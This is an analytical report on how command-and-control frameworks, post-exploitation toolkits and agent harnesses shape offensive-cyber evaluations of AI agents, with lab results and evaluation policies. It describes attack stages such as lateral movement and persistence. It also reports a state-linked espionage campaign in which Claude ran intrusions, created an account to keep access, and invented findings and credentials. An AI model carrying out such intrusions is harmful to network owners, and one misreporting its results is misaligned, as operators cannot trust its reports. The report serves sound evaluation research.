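# Command-and-control frameworks and post-exploitation toolkits in assessments of AI agents

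## What command-and-control frameworks and post-exploitation toolkits do for an agent

An assessment of offensive cyber capability measures how far an AI system can carry out an attack on a computer network. Testers connect a language model to software that lets it act as an agent, give it a practice network and a goal, and record its progress. This software varies greatly between tests. Some agents type commands on an attacker's machine. Others work through a command-and-control (C2) framework, which manages many compromised machines from one server. Criminals use these frameworks, as do penetration testers, who attack a network with its owner's permission. Other agents send short requests that an interface turns into commands.

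The choice of tools affects how a result should be interpreted. An agent that takes over ten machines using software that already contains the exploits, credential theft and bookkeeping shares the credit with the people who wrote that software. The model deserves more of the credit if it takes over the same machines by typing commands, though rarely all of it, because the commands call programs that other people wrote. Dividing the credit requires some knowledge of what the tools do.

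### After the first break-in

An intrusion seldom ends on the machine where it began, because the first computer compromised often belongs to an ordinary employee or runs a minor service, and what the intruder wants is elsewhere. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques by purpose. Its first categories are reconnaissance, resource preparation and initial access. The later ones cover what an intruder does once inside. CyberArk, a security company, describes persistence as keeping a foothold, discovery as working out the environment, and command and control as communicating with compromised systems in order to control them. Other later categories include privilege escalation, credential theft and the removal of data. The categories are in rough order, but an intruder repeats several of them on each new machine.

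Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Attackers can install their own remote-access tools for this, or, as MITRE notes, they can use legitimate credentials with the operating system's own tools, which may be harder to detect. A credential is anything that proves an identity to a computer, such as a password. The second method doesn't require an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). For example, an intruder who has found an administrator's password can log in as the administrator.

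Persistence means keeping access after a restart, a password change or the loss of a session. IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* lists shutdowns and reconfigurations as the events that access has to survive. A session is a live channel through which an operator or agent controls a compromised machine, and it may end when the machine restarts. An open session at the end of a test run is therefore evidence of control, but not of persistence. Testing persistence also requires breaking the session and checking whether the agent can return.

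Many of the networks in these tests run Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. It groups accounts and machines into domains, and each domain has at least one server, called a domain controller, that stores its users' credentials. An attacker who gains administrator rights on a domain controller can take over the rest of the domain, so testers often count captured domains as well as captured accounts.

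For safety, the tests take place in a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence exercises. One public example is Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a deliberately vulnerable lab of five Windows servers in three domains. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company, with a flat layout and common Windows weaknesses. GOAD needs at least 32 to 48 gigabytes of memory and about 190 gigabytes of disk, which is more than some students and academic groups have. Happe and Cito therefore published the logs of their runs so that others can study how agents behaved without building the lab.

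### Metasploit, Sliver and Caldera

A post-exploitation toolkit is a set of tools for finding credentials, gaining privileges or reaching other machines in the later stages of an attack. The category overlaps with C2 frameworks, because a C2 framework usually contains such a toolkit and some toolkits manage sessions as a C2 framework does.

Metasploit, which first appeared in 2003 and now belongs to the security company Rapid7, is mainly a library of packaged attacks. Each module in it is a piece of software that performs one specific action, and Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework* sorts the modules by purpose. An exploit module targets one known vulnerability and delivers a payload, the code that runs on the target if the exploit works. The payload then opens a session in which the operator can run post-exploitation modules, according to Rapid7's *Getting Started*. These modules gather information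 from the machine or extend the operator's access. A listener waits for the incoming connection and then manages it, according to Rapid7's *Getting Started with Metasploit*.

A human operator using Metasploit doesn't have to write exploit code or handle network connections by hand, but still has to decide which module fits the target and what values to enter. Metasploit keeps those values in a table that its modules can share, which saves some repetition. The operator also decides the order of the steps, at least in the free edition, because Rapid7 reserves "task chains", which run several jobs in a set sequence, for its commercial product, Metasploit Pro.

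Operators use Sliver to manage machines that are already compromised. Bishop Fox's *Sliver*, the security firm's page on its open-source software, describes a server, a client program for the operators and implants for Windows, macOS and Linux. An implant is the program that a C2 framework runs on a compromised machine; it sends information back to the server and carries out the server's commands. Several operators can work through one server at the same time. Sliver became public in late 2019 as a tool for security professionals, and Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* (2022) reports that attackers have used it since December 2020, including state-backed groups and gangs that support ransomware.

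Sliver gives its operator one list of machines and a common set of functions for all of them, replacing a collection of separate connections. MITRE's *Sliver* (2021), the program's entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, lists functions for harvesting credentials, transferring files and collecting information about the network. It also lists proxying, which passes traffic through one compromised machine to others that the operator cannot reach directly. None of the techniques in the entry belongs to ATT&CK's persistence category. The entry may be incomplete, and Sliver accepts extensions, but a C2 framework does not necessarily give an agent persistence, and a running implant may be gone after the next restart.

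Caldera adds a component that chooses the next action. MITRE developed it for defenders who want to see their network as an attacker would, without the cost of a human team and without the variation between one human exercise and the next. Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022), in *CALDERA*, describe a central server, implants on the compromised machines and a library of nearly a thousand "abilities", each of which is one small action such as collecting passwords or connecting to a shared folder. (Caldera's own documentation calls the implants "agents"; here that word always means an AI agent.)

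An ability has four main parts: preconditions that must be true before it can run, a command template with blanks for details such as an account name, an optional file to run, and a parser that extracts facts from the output. If one ability finds an account name and a password, the parser stores both as facts, and another ability that needs them can then run with those facts in its blanks. A planner assigns the abilities to the implants. The planners that Alford and colleagues describe work through the abilities in a fixed order of priority, or sort them into stages that imitate the phases of an attack.

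This is scripted emulation that can use facts discovered along the way. Earlier versions of Caldera included planners that worked towards a stated goal, but new abilities arrived faster than the developers could write the formal models that such planning requires. Alford and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the fixed order. If defenders plant fake credentials, a simple planner will keep trying them until none is left, whereas a human attacker would grow suspicious. Caldera entered the Apache Software Foundation's programme for new projects on 19 December 2025, according to the foundation's *Caldera Project Incubation Status*. It is still used mainly to test defences and train defenders, according to Apache Caldera's *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform*, and people can also run it by hand.

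### The layers between a model and a network

A language model produces text, and other software has to turn that text into action. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyberattack agent as a central model with outside software that supplies perception, memory, planning and action. How much that software contributes varies widely.

A **shell** is a program that runs typed commands and returns their output as text. On a standard machine with nothing added, it does little else, so the model itself has to know about weaknesses, word every command exactly, interpret every result and write any attack program it needs.

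**Security tools in the shell** supply much of the technical knowledge the model would otherwise need. A scanner contains the details of network protocols, and an exploit module contains the details of one vulnerability. The model must still know that the tool exists, when it applies and how to call it. Happe and Cito describe penetration-testing tools as fickle and often complex to use, so an agent needs robust ways to notice and repair its own mistakes. The agent can still type any command, so its possible actions remain unlimited.

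A **typed tool interface** replaces free typing with a menu of functions, each with named fields for details such as the target machine or the account. The model chooses a function and fills in the fields. The software then builds the command and can reject an entry of the wrong kind. The model doesn't need to know the command syntax or decide which actions are worth offering, because the menu's designer has already chosen them.

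A **C2 framework** also keeps track of the intrusion. Its server lists the machines under control, sends orders to the implants and returns their output. The model can consult that list instead of remembering which connection leads to which machine, but it still decides which machine to use, what to do there and where to go next. The model can reach the framework through a typed interface or the framework's own command line, and researchers have tried the combination with Caldera's implants.

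An **abstraction layer** is an interface that turns a model's high-level request, such as to search or reach a particular machine, into the many commands that carry it out. The layer selects a method, runs the steps in order, checks the outcome and recovers from small failures, which leaves the model to plan the attack. Incalmo, a toolkit built for language models, works this way. Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which such layers improved the performance of smaller models on networks of several machines.

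The widest term is **harness**, which covers all the software around the model, including tools, prompts, memory, planning and checks on results. Any of the other layers can be part of it. Cochise, the program that Happe and Cito's paper is named after, is a small harness of 630 lines of code, compared with about 4,900 in the core of Incalmo. It divides the work between a planner, which keeps a tree of tasks and chooses the next one, and an executor, which carries it out. The executor runs commands until it judges the task complete or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It then returns a summary, and the harness discards the executor and its memory. A separate store keeps findings and captured accounts, so a password found early is still available hours later.

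Both halves of Cochise use a language model, so the model still chooses the next task. The harness determines when the model chooses and what information it can see at the time, which can make a considerable difference. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source attack harnesses and two general coding assistants on the same set of challenges, and they identify memory management as a key factor in performance. More elaborate harnesses did not reliably perform better. The two coding assistants, with little more than a simple prompt, scored 72 and 69 and beat most of the specialised harnesses. When the researchers removed the external knowledge base from six harnesses, the scores of three improved significantly, mainly because the knowledge base had returned material that did not match the target and misled the agent.

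### Reaching a second machine with a found credential

A single step of lateral movement illustrates the differences between the kinds of tool. In this example, an agent controls one machine in a company's network and has found a file containing an account name and password that a second machine will accept. The agent's task is to gain control of the second machine. The table lists eight things that must be known or decided to complete the task and shows, for a typical tool of each kind, whether the model or the software is responsible for each.

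| What the step requires | Shell with security tools | C2 framework | Abstraction layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the text as a credential for a particular account | Model | Model | Software |
| Choosing the machine to try it on | Model | Model | Model |
| Choosing a remote-access method which that machine will accept | Model | Model | Software |
| Picking the right tool or function and giving it the details in the right form | Model | Model | Software |
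| Getting from the first machine to the second | Model | Software | Software |
| Confirming that the attempt worked | Model | Software | Software |
| Holding the new session open and keeping a record of it | Model | Software | Software |
| Deciding what to do next | Model | Model | Model |
| **Left to the model** | **8** | **5** | **2** |

In the shell, the model has to do all eight itself. The tools handle the individual parts of the login, but the model has to connect them, and a mistake at any point can look like a wrong password. If the model gives up on a valid credential because it used the wrong format, the run may end there.

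The C2 framework maintains connections to compromised machines so that the agent does not have to. When the agent tries to move from the first machine to a second, its commands go through the implant on the first, so the attempt starts inside the network. If it succeeds, a new implant connects to the server and the second machine appears in the framework's list of compromised machines. If it fails, the framework can return an error message, but the model must still work out whether the password, the method or the choice of machine was at fault.

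With the abstraction layer, the model names the second machine and asks for access to it. The layer has already stored the credential in a structured record, and it tries the methods that its designers provided. The model has only two decisions left to make, both about the plan. But if none of the built-in methods suits the target, a model confined to the layer can't use another, even if it knows one that would have worked.

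Caldera can go one stage further. If its library contains a suitable ability, its planner can match the stored account name and password to that ability and start an implant on the second machine without a language model, so the model's count is zero. An agent that only switches on such a planner could compromise many machines, and evaluators would learn almost nothing about the model from the total.

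Dividing the task more finely would change the totals, but small differences in the count can have large effects over a long attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each item right 90 per cent of the time, the software never fails and the model cannot retry. The step then succeeds about 43 per cent of the time in the shell (0.9 to the eighth power), 59 per cent with the C2 framework and 81 per cent with the abstraction layer. For five such steps in a row, the figures fall to about 1.5, 7 and 35 per cent. Real agents can retry and software sometimes fails, so the true gaps may be much smaller. Still, the same model, with the same reliability on each item, could look incapable in one test and dangerous in another.

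### What a "bare shell" usually contains

The simplest setup in these studies is the bare-shell condition, in which the agent types commands on an attacker machine and gets no extra interface, plan or memory. The agent often still has tools, because the attacker machine is often Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for penetration testing that comes with them installed. Kali groups its software into bundles by purpose, including passwords, exploitation and post-exploitation. Rapid7's *Metasploit on Kali Linux 2.0* (2015) confirms that the default installation includes the free Metasploit Framework but not the commercial editions.

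An agent in a bare shell on Kali Linux can therefore use packaged exploits and session-management software. If the machine is connected to the internet, the agent can also install Sliver, which Kali offers as a package. The agent has to know that these programs exist, think of using them and operate them correctly. A study that compares such a shell with a purpose-built toolkit compares interfaces and guidance, rather than tools with no tools. If the agent does better with the toolkit, that is evidence that the model had trouble choosing, operating or coordinating programs, many of which it may already have had.

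Happe and Cito document a setup of this kind. The agent starts with command execution on a Kali machine connected to GOAD, as if it had already broken into the company. Cochise adds a planner and a memory but provides no exploits of its own. In pilot runs against GOAD, the researchers also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal software engineering harness that lacks Cochise's means of managing a long task. It achieved a first exploitation but not a multi-stage compromise. With Cochise, both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 captured at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three runs out of five. The contrast is weak evidence that planning and memory matter even when the tools are already available, and Happe and Cito treat the pilot as an observation about one pairing of model and harness at one time.

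Peng and colleagues came closest to comparing agents with and without tools. They ran one harness, CyberStrikeAI, with its full set of tools and then with a reduced set, and the scores were comparable. Agents that lacked a specialised tool used general ones and wrote their own programs in Python, although this helped little on the hard tasks. The result suggests that a longer list of tools does not necessarily make an agent more capable, but it transfers poorly to lateral movement because the challenges required an agent to recover a hidden piece of text, called a flag, rather than hold several machines in a network at once.

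An easy lab can also hide any difference a C2 framework makes. Happe and Cito conclude that targets as easy as GOAD leave little room to measure further progress, now that a strong model with a small harness can capture all of it in most runs. If an agent with only a Kali shell already takes every domain, a C2 framework cannot raise its score, even if it saves the model a lot of work. The framework's effect would then show only in time, cost or the number of failed attempts, or on a harder network with fewer weaknesses, several separate zones or active defenders.

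## Three views of what a test should credit

Researchers disagree about which of these setups a test should use, partly because they want the result for different purposes. Someone choosing between two models needs to compare the models themselves. Someone estimating the danger from attackers needs to know what a model can do with the tools attackers would give it. Someone deciding whether a toolkit matters needs to know how much it adds to what a particular model can do.

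Let S(m, t) be the share of runs in which model m reaches its goal with toolkit t, and let S(m, 0) be the share in a bare shell. An evaluator who isolates the model reports S(m, 0). An evaluator who tests the whole system looks for the toolkit that gives the highest S(m, t). The toolkit's margin is the difference, S(m, t) − S(m, 0). Suppose an older model succeeds in 10 per cent of runs in the shell and 60 per cent with the toolkit, and a newer model succeeds in 70 per cent in the shell and 80 per cent with the toolkit. It is then correct to say that the model alone has improved by 60 points, that the model with the toolkit has improved by 20, and that the toolkit's margin has fallen from 50 points to 10.

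### Isolating the model

One argument for giving models only a bare shell is that it makes them easier to compare. If every model gets the same machine and instructions, a difference in scores probably comes from the models. For this reason, the American consultancy Booz Allen had each model type commands one at a time, without a tool menu, for the index of attack ability in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026).

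In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested agents on lateral movement through a Windows network, in a project that Canada's National Research Council ran for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They criticise as unrealistic the abstraction layer in the paper that introduced Incalmo, which they call MHBench, after its set of test networks. They accept that language models struggle with raw command lines, as that paper says, but object that the layer hands execution to specialised sub-agents, so the test no longer shows whether the model can notice a malformed command, interpret the error and try again. They regard such failures as a main reason why autonomous operations break down in practice. In their own tests, a routine setup step took four attempts, and they concluded that agents had more trouble carrying out and checking the steps than forming a plan. If they are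 right, a layer that takes over execution leaves the hardest part of the task out of the test.

However, Mamun and colleagues ran their own agents through additional software rather than in a bare shell. One model plans the tasks and chooses the commands, and a component called the cyber agent runs them on the right machine and returns structured output. A second instance of the same model judges whether each task has succeeded. The setup also uses Caldera's implants. Mamun and colleagues left GPT-4o mini out of their results because it could not produce the structured requests that the cyber agent needed, which reflects trouble using the interface as much as trouble attacking a network. Because the model has to write commands that work, the setup still exposes many errors that Incalmo would absorb, but it only partly isolates the model.

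The best objection to testing a model without a toolkit is that attackers can use one. If a public toolkit repairs malformed commands, a model's trouble with commands doesn't protect anyone, and a low score in the shell understates the danger. People who favor shell tests can reply that a toolkit repairs only the errors its designers expected. Real networks contain security software, unreliable remote services and unfamiliar permissions, and an agent that has never had to recover from an error may stop at the first unexpected result. Supporters of shell tests can also use the scores only to rank models, not to predict what an attacker will achieve.

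A fixed toolkit would also allow a fair ranking if every model used it, but it can hide differences between models. In the earlier example of the found credential, the model had to get eight things right in the shell and two with the abstraction layer. Under the same assumptions, a model that is 90 per cent reliable on each item completes the step 2.6 times as often in the shell as one that is 80 per cent reliable, but only 1.3 times as often with the layer. Over five steps in a row, the shell is the worse choice for comparing them, because the more reliable model succeeds in about 1.5 per cent of runs and the other in about 0.01 per cent, so a test of 20 runs would probably record zero successes for both.

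### Testing the system an attacker would use

The argument for testing the whole system starts from the fact that attackers can choose what they use. Booz Allen removed the tools from its own test, yet it describes the combination of model, harness, tools and autonomy as the real unit of cyber risk. The best-documented real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

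The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to tools. Most of the tools were open-source penetration-testing programs, which Anthropic lists by category as network scanners, database exploitation frameworks, password crackers and programs for analysing compiled software. The group's own development work went mainly into connecting these tools. It built separate servers through which Claude could run commands on dedicated penetration-testing machines, control a web browser, analyse code, test for vulnerabilities and confirm that an exploit had worked. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, which many bare-shell tests also use.

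The campaign combined the security tools of a Kali shell with tool interfaces and a custom harness. The harness tracked the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and collected results across sessions. Claude divided the attack into smaller tasks, gave them to other instances of itself and carried them out. Anthropic doesn't name a C2 framework. It mentions a callback channel, but says it was used to confirm exploits, which is a much smaller job than managing implants.

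Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and exploring internal services, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Humans also authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. Claude then tested the credentials against internal databases and other services, and worked out what each one gave access to. In one database intrusion it created an extra account to preserve access, and Anthropic saw evidence that the group later passed lasting access to other teams. So the attacker achieved lateral movement and some form of persistence, apparently without a framework designed to manage them.

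This is good evidence that a capable attacker will build a harness, but it can't show how much the harness contributed. The attackers had no reason to repeat the campaign with a bare shell for comparison, and the account comes from one company that could see only the use of its own model. Even with these tools, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

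Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used AI for lateral movement. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts.

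GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffolding, or harness, which let Claude link the stages of an attack with little human input. They expect scaffolding to become the main way to distinguish the most dangerous actors from others. Anthropic is already developing ways to detect signs of such scaffolding, including long sequences of autonomous actions and attack tools that run through MCP servers.

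The study gives only limited support for that conclusion. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so their percentages don't describe all misuse of Claude. Lateral movement carries a high weight in their scoring, which may account for part of its link with high risk. The evidence on scaffolding comes largely from GTG-1002. Having an agent was not enough to distinguish an actor in the wider sample, where about 80 per cent used Claude Code, and those who used only the chat interface had similar risk scores to those who used only coding agents. Attacks on Active Directory were also fairly rare in the data, even though many tests of lateral movement centre on them.

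More recent cases suggest that this kind of harness is no longer confined to well-funded groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign's operating model in every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It selected these cases because they were notable, so they show that the method has spread but not how common it is. Public agent frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of the same scaffolding to anyone who downloads them.

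Critics of whole-system testing can object that it doesn't separate the danger of a model from the danger of the software around it. Caldera's planner can compromise machines without any language model, and Caldera remains available online even if a developer withholds its model. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model adds to tools that attackers already have. This is S(m, t) minus the result when a scripted planner or a human uses the same toolkit in the model's place. Supporters of whole-system testing can accept this and publish both figures. They would still want the total, because defenders face the complete system.

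### OpenAI's policy on supplying tools

OpenAI's rules for its own tests lean towards crediting the whole system. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The evaluations are supposed to approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, so they use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses and the "best presently-available scaffolds". Evaluators also adjust the test to the access an attacker would have, for example by retraining the model if the company plans to release its weights.

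The policy treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because scaffolding keeps improving. A failure in a bare shell therefore can't show that the model is safe, though a success with a toolkit does show that the model and toolkit are capable together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, also treats results as lower bounds, but it adds that some evaluations can help to rule out a dangerous capability. The two positions are compatible only if the evaluators have good reason to think that a failing model wouldn't succeed with a better harness.

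In the policy, "best" could mean an abstraction layer, a C2 framework or a small harness with a good memory, and the most suitable choice may vary by model. A model can reach Critical, the highest cyber level OpenAI defines, in two ways. A "tool-augmented" model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a goal. Lateral movement falls mainly under the second route, where the definition doesn't mention tools, so it is unclear how much of the attack a toolkit may perform before the result stops counting as the model's.

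OpenAI first applied the Critical label on 1 September 2026, to its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the label as a judgement of what the model can do "with the right tools and access". The label given to the model therefore describes what the model and its tools can do together. The wording may soon change, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

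### Measuring what the toolkit adds

Testing only the model or only the whole system can leave the toolkit's contribution unknown. An evaluator can measure this margin by running the same model on the same network with and without the toolkit. If the toolkit makes a harmless model dangerous, then whether it is published matters, and older models are worth re-evaluating. If it adds almost nothing, evaluators don't need to build it.

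The margin is likely to be temporary, because an abstraction layer mostly does things a better model could do for itself. The strong models that Happe and Cito ran with Cochise did well on GOAD without one. A model can also write a tool it lacks, as Peng and colleagues saw. Guru and colleagues saw more specialised actors using Claude to build C2 infrastructure in the second half of their study period. If a model can build a working toolkit during a test, the difference between the two conditions may largely disappear.

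The credential example shows how a margin could change as models improve. If p is the model's reliability on each item, its chance of completing one step is p⁸ in the shell and p² with the abstraction layer. For five steps in a row, the chances are p⁴⁰ and p¹⁰. The table gives the results as percentages, with the margins in percentage points.

| Reliability on each item | One step: shell | One step: layer | Margin | Five steps: shell | Five steps: layer | Margin |
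|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 16.8 | 64.0 | 47.2 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 90% | 43.0 | 81.0 | 38.0 | 1.5 | 34.9 | 33.4 |
| 99% | 92.3 | 98.0 | 5.7 | 66.9 | 90.4 | 23.5 |

In this simple model, the layer's margin rises and then falls as the AI model becomes more reliable. The margin peaks at a reliability of about 79 per cent for one step and about 95 per cent for five. Over five steps, the weakest AI model gains almost nothing from the layer because it still gets the planning wrong. At 80 per cent reliability, the layer adds 47 points on a single step and 11 on the five-step attack. At 99 per cent, it adds 6 points on the single step and 24 on the longer attack. A toolkit that no longer helps in a short test could therefore still help in a long intrusion. The real curve may look different, since agents can retry and a new AI model may improve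 more at writing commands than at planning.

The strongest objection to calling the margin temporary is that toolkits improve too. OpenAI assumes this in its lower-bound rule, and a better toolkit could reopen a gap that a better model had closed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which summarizes the study by Guru and colleagues, calls scaffolding the "more durable differentiator" between attackers as more of them start using AI for the later stages of an intrusion.

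However, Anthropic's claim is about differences between attackers, while the margin is the difference a toolkit makes to one model, so either can change without the other. If everyone downloads the same public framework, it will no longer distinguish a dangerous group from an ordinary one, but it may help all of them as much as before. A few groups with unusual harnesses might also stand out for years while the typical toolkit becomes unnecessary. Supporters of measuring the margin can accept that it may grow again, as long as evaluators report the model, toolkit and date with each figure.

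### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement depends on whether toolkits change outcomes. To find out, evaluators have to give the same model the same network, goal and budget, with and without the toolkit, and repeat the runs often enough to distinguish a real effect from chance. If the scores match, it makes little difference whether a test isolates the model or supplies the best tools. A large gap would mean a bare-shell score is a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

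When a toolkit does help, who deserves the credit depends on which kind of help made the difference. Toolkits offer several kinds, including ready-made exploits, correct commands, records of captured machines and suggestions about what to do next, and evaluators can remove these one at a time. If most of the gain comes from correct commands, Mamun and colleagues are right that the toolkit conceals an important weakness in the model. If it comes from guidance about the attack, some of what looks like the model's planning is the work of the toolkit's designers. In the Canadian tests, agents generally completed a larger share of their tasks when they had a human-written plan, so guidance can matter even when the model has to write its own commands.

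Evaluators would have to measure separately whether a toolkit helps an agent keep access, by breaking the agent's sessions with and without the framework and comparing how often the agent gets back in. C2 frameworks may have their clearest advantage here, but GTG-1002 is a reason for caution, because an extra account can preserve access without an implant.

One comparison can't show whether the gain survives better models. Evaluators would have to repeat the paired runs with successive models, on networks hard enough that the newest model still sometimes fails in the shell. They would also need to run each model with both the original toolkit and the best current one. A shrinking gain from the original toolkit would suggest that models have learned to do what it does. Runs with the current toolkit would show whether designers have since added something new that helps.

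## Which failures ready-made attack tools repair

Packaged exploits and typed tool interfaces do less for an agent than an abstraction layer such as Incalmo, which takes over whole steps of an attack. They supply a working attack or a correctly formed command, but the model still has to decide when and where to use it. Three studies added such tools to an agent that already had a shell, or removed them, and the results give some idea of how much they help.

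### Two causes of failure

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) first ran five open-source agents on three sets of targets to find out why existing agents fail. The first set, XBOW, consists of 104 web security challenges that typically take one to three steps each. The second contains 13 practice machines that the agent has to take over completely. The third, GOAD, has five servers, and a successful attack takes five to ten steps across several of them.

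The researchers then studied the records of 200 failed runs, 40 from each agent. Two researchers labelled the causes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They called a failure a capability gap if the agent had worked out the right attack but could not carry it out, for instance because it lacked a tool or typed a command wrongly. They called it a complexity barrier if the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same run but could not find its way through the task.

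| Cause of failure | Group | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | Capability gap | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | Capability gap | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | Complexity barrier | 18% |
| Committing too early to one line of attack | Complexity barrier | 16% |
| Gathering information without acting on it | Complexity barrier | 12% |
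| Completing single stages but failing to join them | Complexity barrier | 12% |

Capability gaps therefore made up 42 per cent of the failures and complexity barriers 58 per cent. In the earlier found-credential example, an agent that enters a valid password in the wrong format has a capability gap. An agent that has forgotten the password by the time it reaches the second machine has met a complexity barrier, which a better login tool won't fix.

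The balance between capability gaps and complexity barriers depends heavily on the length of the task. Capability gaps made up 68 per cent of failures on XBOW, while complexity barriers made up 79 per cent on GOAD. The overall split therefore depends partly on how many failures came from each set. Web challenges make up about 85 per cent of all the targets, and if they had supplied the same share of the sample, capability gaps would have accounted for at least 58 per cent of failures. The separate figures for XBOW and GOAD are a better guide than the total.

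To check that tools repair capability gaps, Deng and colleagues gave one of the older agents, the original PentestGPT, the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked. Its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27 to 38 per cent. This supports their claim, but the additions fixed only about one in seven of the agent's earlier failures. If roughly two-thirds of those failures were capability gaps, most of those gaps remained. One possible reason is that a run can contain several obstacles, so an agent that gets one command right may fail at the next step. Documentation is also less effective than a working tool.

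### Adding tools, planning and memory in turn

Deng and colleagues built a new agent, PentestGPT v2, based on this diagnosis. Its tool layer has typed interfaces for 38 security tools. Each interface defines which inputs are valid, turns the output into structured data and lists the conditions that must hold before the tool can run. The layer also contains "skills", which combine several tools and try an alternative if one fails. When the agent meets an unfamiliar service, the layer retrieves documentation, descriptions of known exploits and general guides to common attacks. The 38 tools include Metasploit but not Sliver or any other C2 framework.

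The researchers measured each part's contribution with an ablation, a test that adds or removes components and compares the results. The base agent had raw shell access, a simple prompt and a memory that dropped the oldest text as new text arrived, so it was close to a bare-shell condition. The researchers added the tool layer, a planner and a structured memory to it, one after another. All four versions used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

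| Version of the agent | XBOW tasks completed | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD hosts compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tool layer and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tool layer, planner and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer brought the largest single gain on the web tasks, 14 percentage points, or about 30 per cent of the base agent's failures. On the practice machines it added one, no more than the variation between trials that Deng and colleagues report. On GOAD it added nothing. One would expect this from their classification of failures, since better-formed commands do little to help an agent that gets lost in a network of five servers.

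The planner decides which line of attack is worth pursuing. It gives each one a difficulty score between 0 and 1:

difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled against the other lines of attack. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for a password that has already worked. C is the fraction of the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) that is already full. S is the success rate so far on this line of attack. The agent gathers more information if the score is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. The model chooses between the two if the score falls in between. If the score is still above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent abandons that line, though it may return if it finds a new credential that fits.

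For example, suppose the agent has a working password and a short route ahead, with H at 0.2, E at 1, C at 0.3 and S at 0.5. The score is 0.22, so it attacks. A long route that rests on a guess and has already failed several times might have H at 0.9, E at 0.3, C at 0.6 and S at 0.1. Its score is 0.78, so the agent goes back to gathering information and is close to giving up. With this scoring, the new agent took an average of 5.1 steps down one path on the practice machines before it changed direction, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT.

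The memory stores hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities in a database outside the model's context window, and supplies only the records relevant to the current target. Deng and colleagues attribute the compromise of the fourth GOAD host to credentials that remained available until the agent needed them. A C2 server does part of this work when it lists compromised machines and open sessions. The last row of the table is therefore the closest the study comes to measuring a framework's record-keeping, although the database also holds passwords and notes that a C2 server might not organise this way.

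The study tested the planner and memory only on top of the tool layer, so the table can't show whether their gains on GOAD depend on it. In one of the study's cases, on a hard practice machine, the original PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to crack a password without changing its approach. The new agent gave up sooner and found a way around the login, but the idea came from documentation that its tool layer had retrieved. The planner used that knowledge to overcome the complexity barrier, so the two kinds of repair overlap more than the failures they address.

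Strong models using Cochise captured all of GOAD in most of Happe and Cito's runs without a purpose-built tool layer. Such a layer is evidently not essential on GOAD, at least for models strong enough to use the tools already in Kali.

### What a five-host scale can show

The finding that tools added nothing on GOAD rests on a very coarse measure, the number of hosts taken out of five. An agent gets no credit for finding more accounts, making fewer errors or nearly taking a third host. Deng and colleagues also report the best of three trials for hosts and machines, so the count does not show some changes in reliability. A version that takes two hosts in only one trial scores the same as one that takes two in all three.

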